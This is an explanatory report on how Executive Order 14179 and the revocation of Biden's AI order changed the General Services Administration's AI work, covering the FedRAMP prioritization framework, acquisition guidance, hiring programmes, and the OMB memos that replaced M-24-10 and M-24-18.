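# Executive Order 14179 and the revocation of Biden's AI order: effects on the General Services Administration

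## What Biden's AI order asked of GSA

Executive Order 14179, which President Donald Trump signed on January 23, 2025, set a new federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI). It required agencies to review their actions under an earlier AI order by President Joe Biden and undo any that conflicted with the new policy. Trump had revoked Biden's order three days earlier, along with many others, in Executive Order 14148. Biden's order had assigned several tasks to the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for the whole US government.

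Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) (the "Biden order"), on October 30, 2023. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted more than 100 requirements in it. Most applied to other departments. Commerce, for example, had to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety-test results. The order fills about 35 pages in the Federal Register but names GSA in only three places, all in section 10, which covers the government's own use of AI.

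### GSA, executive orders and OMB memoranda

GSA is the government's landlord and purchasing office, and it also runs technology services that other agencies share. In April 2024 GSA reported nearly 370 million rentable square feet of property and over $100 billion in products and services under its contracts. The contracts matter most for AI. GSA negotiates terms with a vendor once, and other agencies then place orders on those terms. GSA's Technology Transformation Services division builds shared digital tools and brings technologists into government through fellowships.

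GSA also runs the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which checks whether cloud services are secure enough for government use. A cloud service is software that runs on a vendor's servers and reaches users over the internet, as most commercial AI products do. The programme saves repeated work by letting any agency reuse a single security review, an approach FedRAMP (2024) sums up as "Do Once, Use Many Times".

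The FedRAMP review was slow. FedScoop's *Trump administration scraps AI-focused framework for FedRAMP* describes two routes that companies have taken since the programme began in 2011. Either a federal agency sponsored the company through the process, or the company won approval from a joint board that favoured products in high demand. The Biden administration later replaced that board and ordered a move to a single route. Many companies complained about the time and money the process took. By April 2025, FedRAMP had only just passed 400 authorized products (FedRAMP, 2025). Reviewers check only whether federal data is secure inside a system. If an accounting system comes through, former acting director Brian Conrad told FedScoop, "FedRAMP is not evaluating if one plus one equals two." Nor do reviewers check whether a chatbot's answers are right.

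An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can set priorities and deadlines for agencies, but it cannot appropriate money or override a statute, and a later president can revoke it. Under Section 13 of the Biden order, agencies were to carry it out consistent with applicable law and subject to available funds. Under the same section, the order gave nobody a right enforceable in court, so a software company that GSA kept waiting past a deadline could not have sued under it. GSA signs contracts and runs FedRAMP under laws that Congress passed, and the order only directed how GSA should use those powers for AI.

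Many of an order's instructions reach agencies through memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies carry out presidential policy. These memoranda turn broad aims into specific duties. The White House (2025) said OMB had revised a later pair of AI memos "at the direction of the Executive Order", and the process was the same under Biden. Section 10.1(b) of Biden's order gave OMB 150 days to issue guidance on federal use of AI. OMB issued it as memorandum M-24-10, and each agency then had to explain how it would comply. GSA's *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* (2024), published that September, describes an AI Governance Board and an AI Safety Team that review proposed uses of AI inside the agency.

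### Three assignments, mostly about speed

The first assignment, in section 10.1(f)(ii), was due within 90 days, by January 28, 2024. GSA had to issue a framework for moving important new technologies up the FedRAMP queue, starting with generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. The framework had to apply for at least two years.

Section 10.1(h) gave GSA 180 days, until April 27, 2024, to make it easier for agencies to buy generative AI and "specialized computing infrastructure" through government-wide contracts. The wording was loose, requiring GSA only to "take steps", and the order suggested that a resource guide for purchasing staff would be enough. It did not require GSA to negotiate any new contracts.

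The order's third mention of GSA is in Section 10.2(b), which created an AI and Technology Talent Task Force, due to meet within 45 days. Its members included the director of GSA's Technology Transformation Services.

A few other provisions touched GSA without naming it:

- Section 10.1(g) asked the board of the Technology Modernization Fund, a pot of money for upgrading agency systems that GSA administers, to consider favouring AI projects for at least a year.
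- Section 10.2(c) told several talent programmes to plan for rapid AI recruitment. Two of them, the Presidential Innovation Fellowship and the United States Digital Corps, sit inside GSA.
- Section 4.5(d) asked the council that writes federal purchasing rules, of which GSA is a member, to consider changes reflecting future guidance on labelling AI-generated content.

GSA's role under the order was to carry out policy. Its administrator was not among the 28 officials Biden named to the new White House AI Council.

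All three assignments pushed the government to use more AI, and sooner. So did Section 10.1(f)(i), the paragraph just before the FedRAMP assignment, which discouraged agencies from "imposing broad general bans or blocks" on generative AI. An agency worried about a particular service should assess its risk and limit access where necessary. Agencies should otherwise give staff secure generative AI tools, with safeguards, at least for experiments and routine tasks that posed little risk to people's rights.

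Most of what Biden's order asked of GSA in particular was meant to speed up the government's use of AI, so it is misleading to describe the order as a restraint on GSA that Trump removed. The order did restrain the government's use of AI, but through OMB. Section 10.1(b) called for minimum risk-management practices wherever AI affected people's rights or safety, such as checks for discrimination, continuous monitoring, and human review of adverse decisions. GSA had to follow those practices when it used AI, as other agencies did, but it did not write them.

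GSA's work on AI began before Biden's order. In a separate review of older federal AI requirements, GAO found that GSA had fully met the ones it examined, having set up an AI Center of Excellence.

### The FedRAMP framework

GSA met the 90-day deadline with a draft of FedRAMP's *Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework* (2024), dated January 26, two days early. It received more than 200 comments on the draft and announced the final version on June 27, 2024, in *Making access to AI a priority* (2024).

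Four kinds of product qualified: chat interfaces, tools that write or debug code, image generators that work from text prompts, and general-purpose application programming interfaces (APIs) offering any of those abilities. An API lets an agency's programmers build a company's AI model into their own software. GSA expected to prioritize up to twelve services at first, with up to three of each kind, according to Nextgov's *FedRAMP unveils new framework for prioritizing emerging tech* (2024), and could raise the number if agencies wanted more.

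Under the draft, FedRAMP would have judged AI services against pre-defined benchmarks. The comments led to a final version that instead used model cards, which are standard documents describing a model's purpose and limitations. This was easier on vendors, since a developer typically writes its own model card. Another change protected agencies by allowing a company with priority to use government data for general AI training only if the agency opted in.

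To apply, a company filled in two forms. One described the product. The other, submitted separately for each customer, measured demand on a points scale that FedRAMP's *Emerging Technologies Prioritization Criteria and Guidance* (2024) sets out:

| Type of demand | Points each | Most that could count |
|---|---|---|
| Current federal customer | 1 | No limit |
| Indirect customer (an already authorized cloud service that uses the product) | 0.5 | 4 |
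| Potential customer (for example, an agency whose request for proposals the company had answered) | 0.25 | 8 |

A company needed at least one current customer and at least three points, which it could reach with, for example, one current customer, two indirect customers and four potential ones. FedRAMP counted two bodies within the same department, such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, as two customers. It also counted an agency as a "current" customer if the agency was merely willing to partner with the company to get the product authorized, so a start-up with no federal sales could qualify. If too many companies applied, however, those with the most demand went first, which favoured vendors that already had many federal customers.

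A prioritized service started its FedRAMP review earlier, but went through the same review as any other product, to the same security standard. Federal News Network's *FedRAMP finalizes ‘fast pass’ approval process for AI tools* uses a nickname that oversells the scheme. Priority applied only to FedRAMP's own queue, so it did not shorten delays at the agency sponsoring a product.

The first application window closed on August 31, 2024, and GSA promised initial decisions in September. FedRAMP had planned two windows a year, but later switched to accepting applications at any time. When FedScoop reported in early 2025 that the framework had ended with the Biden order, it named no service that had received priority. The AI tools it said agencies could already use, including OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, came from cloud providers that already had FedRAMP authorization. The framework had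 run for just under seven months when Trump took office, though it was intended to last two years or more. There is little public evidence that it had brought any AI product to agencies sooner than the ordinary queue would have.

### The acquisition guide

GSA published its *Generative AI and Specialized Computing Infrastructure Acquisition Resource Guide* on Monday, April 29, 2024, two days after the 180-day deadline for the second assignment, which fell on a Saturday. The guide is a website for contracting officers, who can commit the government to a purchase, and the colleagues who help them. It covers generative AI at civilian agencies and excludes other kinds of AI, as well as defence and intelligence. GSA labelled it version 1.0 and stated that its advice was non-binding. The team that wrote it used generative AI for early drafts of a few sections, which specialists then revised.

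Much of the guide consists of questions. Some, such as "What specific problems does the agency want to solve?", are meant to prevent unnecessary purchases. GSA reasoned that an agency might find it already owned a suitable tool, possibly one without AI, or that the problem was not worth the money. A longer list about data covers whether the vendor stores what staff type into the system, what the vendor may do with it, where the training data came from, and whether anyone has found biases in it. Other questions include "Who owns the model once the contract ends?" and "Could the intended use case have an impact on rights or safety?" The latter is the test that triggered OMB's minimum practices.

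GSA's practical advice leaned towards small, quick purchases. It suggested that the fastest option might be to use the generative AI already appearing in office software and cloud platforms that agencies were paying for. It advised agencies that needed something new to first try several products in a sandbox, a walled-off test environment. Sandboxes usually cost little enough to fall under the government's simplified purchasing rules. Agencies could then use the results to decide what to write into the contract.

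GSA was more cautious about cost. Vendors might charge by the user, by the amount of data going in and out, by tier of features, or by a mix of these, and the guide warns that costs "can add up quickly and unpredictably". In one example, a reseller charged $20 a month per user for ordinary office software and another $20 for its AI features. Safeguards for rights and safety could also raise running costs, and the guide says efficiency gains "may need to be significant just to break-even".

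The order had also mentioned specialized computing infrastructure (the powerful chips, computers and networks that AI developers use to build and run models), but this infrastructure got much less attention. GSA explained in a companion post, *Generative AI and Specialized Computing Infrastructure Acquisition Resource Guide now available*, that most agencies would access generative AI through the cloud and only some might need to build a little hardware capacity of their own.

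The guide quotes the Biden order at length, uses the order's definition of generative AI, and refers readers to M-24-10 and the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. But its advice on sandboxes, pricing and data ownership would have been just as sound without these documents.

### The hiring surge

GSA's third job was to help bring AI specialists into government. The task force was to speed up and track hiring across agencies, spread good recruiting practices, and report to the president within 180 days. GSA helped steer this work through its seat on the task force while also hiring for itself.

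According to GSA's compliance plan, the agency hired data scientists, computer engineers and similar staff using direct-hire authority, which lets managers skip parts of the usual competitive process. It also recruited students and recent graduates through the government's Pathways Programs. The new staff were to strengthen AI teams in Technology Transformation Services and in the office of the chief information officer. GSA also put an "AI Talent Lead" in its human resources office. For the rest of the government, it led an AI Community of Practice that offered training tracks in purchasing, leadership and policy, and technical work. The plan's section on talent does not give the number of people GSA had hired.

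For *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), GAO reviewed 13 of the order's management and talent requirements and found that agencies had carried out all of them. It chose requirements that were due by the end of March 2024 and had a clear product, and its auditors read agency documents and interviewed officials. The review is good evidence that agencies had made the arrangements for the hiring surge on time, but it did not measure how many AI specialists GSA gained from the surge.

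## How the order was revoked and what became of GSA's assignments

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, by signing Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) (the "rescission order"). The AI order is item (ggg) in Section 2, which lists the Biden orders and memoranda being revoked. Trump put the total at 78 in a follow-up order that March, *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The rescission order's opening section criticises diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy but does not mention AI.

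Three days later, Trump gave reasons concerning AI in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025, the "Trump order"). Section 1 calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and for removing barriers to American innovation. Section 2 makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Section 3 uses the definition of AI from a 2021 statute, the same definition GSA had used in its acquisition guide.

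Section 2(ggg) of the rescission order revoked Biden's order, as correctly noted in the US Code's editorial notes, which Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* reproduces. People often attribute the revocation to Executive Order 14179, partly because of that order's own wording. Section 1 states that the order "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", but no later section revokes anything, and section 5 refers to Biden's order as already "revoked". Trump added to the confusion in a December 2025 order on state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where he wrote that he had revoked his predecessor's policy "pursuant to Executive Order 14179".

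GSA's assignments lost their legal basis on January 20. Executive Order 14179 then required a review of what agencies had already done under Biden's order.

### The review in section 5

Section 5(a) put three White House officials in charge of the review: the president's science adviser, the special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser. They had to immediately examine every policy, directive, regulation or other action agencies had taken under Biden's order. They could involve whichever agency heads they considered relevant.

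The officials were to identify any action that was, or might be, inconsistent with the policy of global AI dominance or an obstacle to it. The head of the responsible agency then had to suspend, revise or rescind that action, or propose doing so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". Agencies might need to propose changes to regulations because they usually cannot repeal them without first asking for public comment. If an agency could not finish at once, it had to grant in the meantime all the exemptions that the old rules allowed, such as waivers.

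The order named only two documents for revision, OMB's memoranda on using AI (M-24-10) and buying AI (M-24-18). Section 5(b) gave OMB 60 days, until March 24, 2025, to make them consistent with the new policy. OMB released the replacements in April.

Section 6 contains much the same limits on legal authority, funding and lawsuits as Biden's order.

The Trump order does not mention GSA. It affected GSA's AI work only if the three officials found that part of it failed the test. The order set no deadline for finishing the review and did not require the officials to publish the results. GSA's work also fell under a second review. Section 3(b) of the rescission order required the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to examine actions taken under all the revoked orders, and to rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate. Neither review appears to have produced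 a public finding about a GSA AI programme.

### What the revocation cancelled

Revoking an executive order withdraws the president's instructions, including any deadlines and conditions. Guidance that agencies wrote in response normally stands until they withdraw it, because they issued it themselves. Both of Trump's orders required reviews of actions taken under Biden's order, which would have had little point if those actions had all lapsed on January 20.

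The clearest example is M-24-10, which OMB wrote because Biden's order required it. The memo stayed in effect for more than two months after the order was revoked, until OMB issued a new memo that "rescinds and replaces" it, according to PYMNTS's *White House Gives Federal Agencies Greater Flexibility in Adopting AI*.

For GSA, the main immediate effect was on the FedRAMP framework. The requirement to keep the framework for at least two years lapsed on January 20, so GSA could drop it. GSA could also have kept it, because its authority over FedRAMP did not come from Biden's order.

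Some AI duties in Biden's order survived its revocation because they rested on statutes. Section 10.1(e) directed OMB to issue yearly instructions for the lists that agencies publish of their AI uses. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires these lists, which began under an executive order that Trump signed in December 2020 and did not revoke, so OMB sent agencies new instructions dated June 27, 2025. FedScoop's *Trump admin issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting* described the process as similar to the Biden administration's, "albeit slimmer". The 2022 Act also sets aims for agencies' AI contracts, and Biden's order had directed OMB to advance those aims.

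Laws that apply to AI without mentioning it were also unaffected. The law firm Cooley made this point to employers in *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025), after the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Department of Labor took down AI guidance. One document the EEOC removed dated from May 2023, five months before Biden signed his order, so it could not have been issued under that order. By removing it, the EEOC went further than section 5 required.

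### The end of the FedRAMP framework

The FedRAMP framework was the first of GSA's assignments to end. FedScoop reported that the administration had eliminated it as part of revoking Biden's order, and Business of Tech's *FedRAMP Shake Up* (2025) covered the news on February 5, 2025. Biden's order would have kept the framework in place until at least June 2026.

The evidence for how it ended is thin. FedScoop relied on one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the matter, and GSA did not respond to its questions before publication. GSA does not seem to have published a notice or given a reason.

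The framework is unlikely to have failed the test in section 5, because a scheme for moving AI products up a queue is hard to describe as an obstacle to AI dominance. GSA more likely stopped the scheme because the order requiring it had been revoked, which is also how FedScoop presented it. If so, the revocation's first effect on GSA was to end a measure that favoured AI companies.

Those companies could then apply to FedRAMP on the same terms as any other cloud provider, or reach agencies through a provider that already had authorization. The largest AI developers were already doing the latter. OpenAI sold through Microsoft, and Anthropic worked with Palantir and Amazon Web Services. According to FedScoop, both were also considering authorizations of their own, which would let them sell to agencies directly. The change probably mattered more to small companies without such partners. FedRAMP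 began prioritizing AI again in August 2025, under a different scheme.

### Fellowships and staff cuts

Biden's order created the AI and Technology Talent Task Force, on which GSA had a seat, so the revocation removed the task force's mandate. By then the task force had done much of its work. A 2024 progress report, *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government*, reported that more than 150 people had been hired into AI and related roles across the government since Biden signed the order. It projected that the technology talent programmes would bring in 94 by that summer.

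The revocation ended the special push for AI hiring but left GSA's own two programmes in place, because they did not depend on Biden's order. The US Digital Corps recruits people early in their careers, and the Presidential Innovation Fellowship brings experienced technologists into agencies for a year. FedScoop's *GSA announces a fresh cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows* recounts that the fellowship began in 2012 and that President Barack Obama made it permanent by executive order in 2015.

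They lost people for another reason. In February 2025 the administration was dismissing probationary and short-term staff across the government, a campaign associated with Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency. GSA's Technology Transformation Services lost dozens of employees in one day, including innovation fellows, according to a WIRED report cited in The Daily Beast's *Dozens Fired in DOGE's Latest Coercive Move on Key Agency*. The Digital Corps was reportedly a target too. Fellows serve limited terms, so they were vulnerable to these cuts whatever they worked on.

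GSA then closed 18F, a team of software specialists that had grown out of the innovation fellowship and helped other agencies build digital services. Accounting Today's *Trump shutters Obama-era tech office* quotes an email to staff in which GSA official Thomas Shedd wrote that the agency had identified 18F as "non-critical" during a reduction in force. He attributed the decision to leaders in the administration and GSA, and did not mention either of Trump's orders on AI. GSA may well have lost more AI expertise through these cuts than through the revocation, but there is no public count of the AI specialists who left.

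Both programmes survived. In April 2026 GSA announced 17 new innovation fellows to work at ten agencies. GSA's administrator, Edward Forst, presented the class in the announcement as part of Trump's own mandate for a highly skilled technology workforce. GSA had also been hiring technologists for USAi, its shared platform for trying out AI models.

The Digital Corps held a graduation for 71 fellows in the summer of 2026, its largest class so far. Chris Kuang, who directs the programme, reported in *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort* (2026) that 87% of them were staying in government full time. Three graduates had redesigned FedRAMP's website and its listing of approved products. Kuang's account does not cover how the programme recovered from the cuts reported in 2025.

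### The acquisition guide and GSA's cancellation memos

It is less clear what happened to the acquisition guide. GSA does not appear to have announced the guide's withdrawal and may never have formally cancelled it. GSA's 2024 press release about the guide now carries a banner reading "This is archived information", a general warning that contact details and links may be out of date. The banner is weak evidence about the guide itself because it applies to the press release.

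The guide's advice was not binding, so GSA had no pressing need to cancel it. By April 2025, however, parts of it were obsolete because they referred contracting officers to a revoked executive order and an OMB memo that was no longer in force.

In other areas, GSA formally cancelled Biden-era documents by name. On January 23, 2025, the day Trump signed his AI order, it issued two memos. In one, it rescinded six climate documents, including its plan for managing climate risk (GSA, 2025). In the other, it rescinded its diversity plan and two orders on setting pay, and told staff to remove references to diversity programmes from its websites (GSA, 2025). It had issued at least six more memos by February 11.

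Two of these dealt with technology:

- GSA's *Termination of Climate Policies and Directives, Energy Act of 2020* (2025), dated January 28, cancelled a best-practice guide on sustainable information technology and a glossary for people buying it.
- GSA's *Termination of Climate Policies and Directives and DEI language, AA-2024-03* (2025), dated February 3, removed diversity language from the requirements for software pilots.

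The January 28 memo is the closest comparison with the AI guide, because in it GSA formally cancelled advice about buying technology. Neither memo cancelled anything on AI.

The others did not either. GSA's memo of January 27 covered electric-vehicle charging and a purchasing letter, and GSA's *Termination of Climate Policies and Directives, 1100.1* (2025) covered the agency's response to climate change. GSA's *Revision of Climate Policies and Directives and DEI language* (2025) revised documents including a committee charter. The last of the eight, GSA's *Termination of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), cancelled outdated Covid-19 safety instructions and an expired arrangement for granting waivers.

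All eight memos cite the rescission order, which also revoked Biden's AI order, so GSA could have used them to cancel its AI documents too. The memos also told the heads of GSA's offices to look for more policies to rescind, at first with a day's notice or less. Memos 008 and 009 in the series are hard to trace, however, and either could in principle have covered AI.

GSA's own figures do not close that gap. In February 2025 it wrote a guide to help other agencies carry out similar reviews, the *GSA Policy Review Playbook*. In it, GSA (2025) reported the following:

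| Result of GSA's review | Policies |
|---|---|
| Reviewed | 1,323 |
| No action needed | 920 |
| Rescinded | 27 |
| Revised | 9 |

The remaining 367 are unexplained. GSA's *Policy Playbook Review* (2025), an email to agency heads, repeated the total of 36 policies rescinded or revised and put their combined length at 100,286 words.

The playbook sorts the 36 policies by topic, including diversity, climate, cutting costs and removing red tape. It has no category for AI, but it does have a catch-all category and does not name the individual policies, so an AI document could be among them. GSA suggested that reviewers use AI to compare new executive orders with existing policies. It listed a policy restricting the use of generative AI on non-public information as one of the difficulties.

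GSA's Biden-era directive on staff use of AI, 2185.1A, was still in place more than eight months after the revocation, when *AI strategies and compliance plan* (Whitman, 2025) set out the agency's plans on September 30, 2025. On November 4, GSA (2025) issued an updated version, 2185.1B, to match the two memos that OMB had issued to replace M-24-10 and M-24-18.

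## How the rules for using and buying AI were rewritten

The Trump order changed GSA's rules most directly through OMB. OMB's new director, Russell Vought, signed replacements for the two Biden-era memoranda on April 3, 2025, ten days after the order's deadline. M-25-21 replaced M-24-10 on using AI, and M-25-22 replaced M-24-18 on buying it.

OMB could not cancel the old memos without replacing them. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required guidance on agencies' use of AI, and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 required a way to align AI contracts with that guidance. These laws help explain why much of the Biden-era structure survived.

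The rules protecting people affected by an agency's AI changed more than the way agencies organise and supervise it. A White House fact sheet, reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement*, said the new policies "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction" from the Biden administration's. FedScoop's *Trump White House releases guidance for AI use, acquisition in government* observed that "much appears similar", which fits the organisation and supervision of AI.

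### One risk category instead of two

Biden's OMB director, Shalanda Young, set the earlier rules for using AI in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), the memo numbered M-24-10. Young required safeguards for two categories of AI:

- "Rights-impacting" AI produced output that served as a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on a particular person or organisation, for example on their civil rights or their access to housing or healthcare.
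- "Safety-impacting" AI could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or valuable government assets.

M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), merged the "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories into "high-impact AI". The new definition keeps the "principal basis" test and covers most of what the old ones did, but no longer mentions the environment or elections.

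Each memo also lists uses that OMB presumes to be risky. Young's two lists had 28 entries in total, and Vought's single list has 15. Vought's list merged some entries and dropped several uses, including running election systems, detecting emotions or deception, monitoring students, and recommending who should have custody of a child. An unlisted use still counts as high-impact if it meets the definition, but the agency has to determine that itself.

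Agencies can now exempt a listed use more easily. Under M-24-10, only an agency's chief AI officer could decide that a listed use did not meet the definition. The officer needed a documented risk assessment and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Under Vought's memo, another "appropriate agency official" can make the decision and notify the chief AI officer in writing. The chief AI officer can overrule it and must give OMB the paperwork on request. Agencies must still publish a summary of each decision.

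### Safeguards kept, softened and dropped

M-24-10 set out fifteen minimum practices, nine for both safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI and six more for rights-impacting AI alone. M-25-21 has seven. The actual cut was smaller than this difference suggests, because Vought combined some of the old practices.

| Safeguard | Young, M-24-10 | Vought, M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Required | Required |
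| Impact assessment and independent review | Required | Required, with a cost analysis and a signature from the person accepting the risk |
| Human review of a system in use | At least once a year | Periodic, where feasible |
| Telling people about an adverse decision involving AI | Required for rights-impacting AI | Not required |
| Human review and appeal | Required for rights-impacting AI, where practicable | Required for all high-impact AI, when appropriate |
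| Choosing a human alternative | Required for rights-impacting AI, where practicable | Mentioned only for pilots, when possible |
| Comparing performance across demographic groups | Required for rights-impacting AI | No specific requirement |
| Public consultation | Agencies had to consult affected communities | Agencies must give the public a way to send feedback, where appropriate |

The appeal requirement became formally broader, since it now covers uses that affect only safety. But dropping the notice requirement weakens appeals, because people who do not know that AI contributed to a refusal are less likely to challenge the AI's role.

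The rules on discrimination also changed substantially. Young told agencies to check whether a system performed significantly worse for some demographic groups and to reduce harmful differences. If they could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, they had to stop using the system for decisions. Under M-25-21, agencies must describe any information about legally protected groups in the system's data, plan how to deal with harms such as unlawful discrimination, and watch for possible breaches of civil rights law. OMB no longer specifically tells agencies to compare results between groups, though a careful agency would probably still do so.

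The rules on waivers hardly changed. A chief AI officer can still waive a safeguard if following it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must still report the waiver to OMB within 30 days.

Vought added an exemption in M-25-21 that lets a pilot programme go ahead without the full safeguards if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it. The agency must still apply the safeguards where practicable and, when possible, let people opt in or out. M-25-21 does not specify how many users or months count as "limited". Under M-24-10, agencies could skip the safeguards only when assessing a possible purchase or running controlled tests.

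Agencies also got more time. Young had required them to adopt the safeguards by December 1, 2024 or stop using the AI, unless they obtained an extension or waiver. Vought gave them until April 3, 2026, 16 months later, to document that they were following the new safeguards. The old ones had been compulsory for only four months when OMB replaced them, so agencies had little time to learn how well they worked.

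Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told FedScoop that the new guidance "maintains core AI governance requirements" on paper, but he doubted whether everyone would follow it, particularly the Department of Government Efficiency. He was right about the core requirements, since agencies must still have a chief AI officer, keep a public inventory of their AI uses, and stop high-impact uses that break the rules. Larger agencies also still need a governance board.

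Even on paper, though, the memo gives individuals less protection. M-25-21 has no equivalent of the old notice requirement or the comparison between demographic groups, which were both specific duties. The overall loss is smaller than the table might suggest, because Young had qualified many of the old protections with phrases such as "where practicable" and made exceptions for law enforcement and fraud investigations.

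### The rules for buying AI

Young signed M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), on September 24, 2024. OMB released it on October 3, promising to manage risks and promote competition, according to the White House's *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024).

The memo gave agencies until December 1, 2024 to bring existing contracts for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into compliance. For other AI, it covered contracts that agencies put out to bid on or after March 23, 2025. OMB replaced the memo eleven days after that date.

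*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), or M-25-22, replaced M-24-18. It covers contracts put out to bid from September 30, 2025, and older contracts only when an agency renews or extends them after that date. Vought cancelled M-24-18 immediately, so for almost six months neither memo set terms for new AI contracts. Both memos exclude national security systems and common commercial software in which AI is a minor feature, such as a word processor that suggests text.

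The rules on government data barely changed. Under both memos, agencies must permanently bar vendors from training commercial AI on non-public agency data, or on AI output based on that data, without the agency's consent. Contracts must also state what the government and the vendor each own.

Both memos also include measures to prevent vendor lock-in, where an agency cannot afford to switch suppliers. Under these, vendors should pass on the knowledge needed to run a system, make data and models easy to move, give agencies rights to code written under the contract, and be open about prices. Both memos suggest favouring vendors that avoid bulk pricing and exclusive discounts designed to concentrate an agency's spending. Vought left out Young's request for cloud services without "egress fees", which are charges for taking data elsewhere.

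Vought dropped several more detailed terms that Young had wanted in contracts:

- Vendors would report serious AI incidents within 72 hours, or another suitable period depending on severity.
- Vendors of general-purpose generative AI would make realistic AI-generated images, audio and video identifiable as such.
- The same vendors would document the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.
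- Vendors of facial recognition would submit their systems to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for evaluation, where practicable.

Agencies can still ask for these things, but M-25-22 contains no equivalent contract terms. It says OMB will provide agencies with further "playbooks" on subjects including biometrics and generative AI.

The main addition is a preference for American-made AI. Vought made it policy to "maximize the use of AI products and services" developed and produced in the United States, as far as the law allows. M-25-22 sets no quota, does not ban foreign products, and does not explain how to decide whether a product is American. Agencies were already getting AI from American companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI, so the preference probably redirected few purchases at first.

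The case that the new rules weakened protections is stronger for using AI than for buying it. The government kept its main commercial safeguards, and M-25-22 requires contracts to let agencies test and monitor the AI they buy. Most of what it lost was information from vendors about incidents, model testing and biometric accuracy.

### GSA's tasks under M-25-22

Vought gave GSA two assignments. The first, due within 100 days, by July 12, 2025, was to work with OMB and other agencies on a plan to release public guides to buying AI. The guides would explain which legal powers, purchasing methods and existing contracts agencies could use, and the drawbacks of each. GSA had done similar work in its 2024 acquisition guide. The deadline applied only to the plan, not to publishing the guides.

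GSA's second task was to build an online repository where agencies could share resources for buying AI, such as standard contract clauses and the prices they had negotiated. It was due within 200 days, by October 20, 2025. In M-24-18, Young had only suggested that GSA explore the idea, without a deadline.

It is unclear whether GSA completed either task on time. Whitman's September 2025 compliance plan, written between the two deadlines, does not mention the planned guides or the purchasing repository, though it describes a general knowledge repository run by GSA's AI Community of Practice. The lack of a public announcement is weak evidence that GSA missed the deadlines, because GSA did not have to publish its plan for the guides and only executive branch agencies can use the purchasing repository.

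### GSA's own AI directive

GSA's rules for its own staff changed later than OMB's rules for agencies. In June 2024, GSA had issued directive 2185.1A, which extended an earlier policy on generative AI to AI in general. It remained in force for more than nine months after Trump revoked Biden's order, until GSA replaced it with 2185.1B on November 4, 2025. The replacement still came before December 29, the deadline M-25-21 set for agencies to update their policies.

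According to Whitman, GSA had planned a new directive, 2185.2, titled *Accelerating Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence at GSA*. Instead, it revised the old directive, keeping the title *Use of Artificial Intelligence at GSA* for version 2185.1B. It used the new title for version 2185.1C, signed on March 11, 2026 (GSA, 2026).

Version 2185.1C covers employees and contractors. It encourages American-made AI, calls for regular risk assessments, and directs GSA to be ready to shut down systems that break the rules. It also accounts for M-26-04, a later OMB memo. The directive's background section cites two statutes and several OMB documents but not the Trump order, which affected GSA's staff rules through OMB.

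GSA largely kept its oversight structure. In September 2025 it still had its AI Governance Board, also known as the Evidence-Based Data Governance Executive (EDGE) Board. The deputy administrator chaired the board, and its members included the heads of privacy and civil rights. An AI Oversight Committee reviewed proposed uses, as the AI Safety Team had done in 2024. Whitman also gives the committee the job of finding new opportunities to use AI, so the same group both promotes AI and checks its risks.

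GSA also kept safeguards that OMB no longer required. Under Whitman's plan, GSA would check "higher-impact" AI systems for bias before using them, notify people they negatively affected, and offer a way to opt out where practicable. The plan reports that GSA had not waived any safeguards.

These rules closely resemble M-24-10, and GSA published them while still working under its Biden-era directive. GSA may have carried them over from the earlier policy rather than deliberately choosing to go further than OMB. Its public summary of the 2026 directive does not list individual safeguards, so it is unclear whether that directive kept them.

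### Face matching in Login.gov

GSA runs Login.gov, the account that people use to sign in to many federal services. To confirm someone's identity, its software can compare a new photo of the person's face with the photo on an identity document. When this kind of AI controls access to systems for claiming benefits, OMB presumed it to be rights-impacting under M-24-10 and presumes it to be high-impact under M-25-21.

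Suppose a woman needs Login.gov to apply for a benefit, and the software wrongly reports that her photos do not match. M-24-10 would have required GSA to test beforehand whether such errors were more common for some demographic groups, and to consult the people likely to be affected. After the failed match, GSA would probably have had to tell her that AI had led to an adverse decision and, where practicable, give her a way to have a person reconsider it.

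A person's right to refuse face matching altogether was less certain. Young did not require an opt-out for AI used only to prevent or investigate fraud, but noted that other guidance might require one for biometric identity checks.

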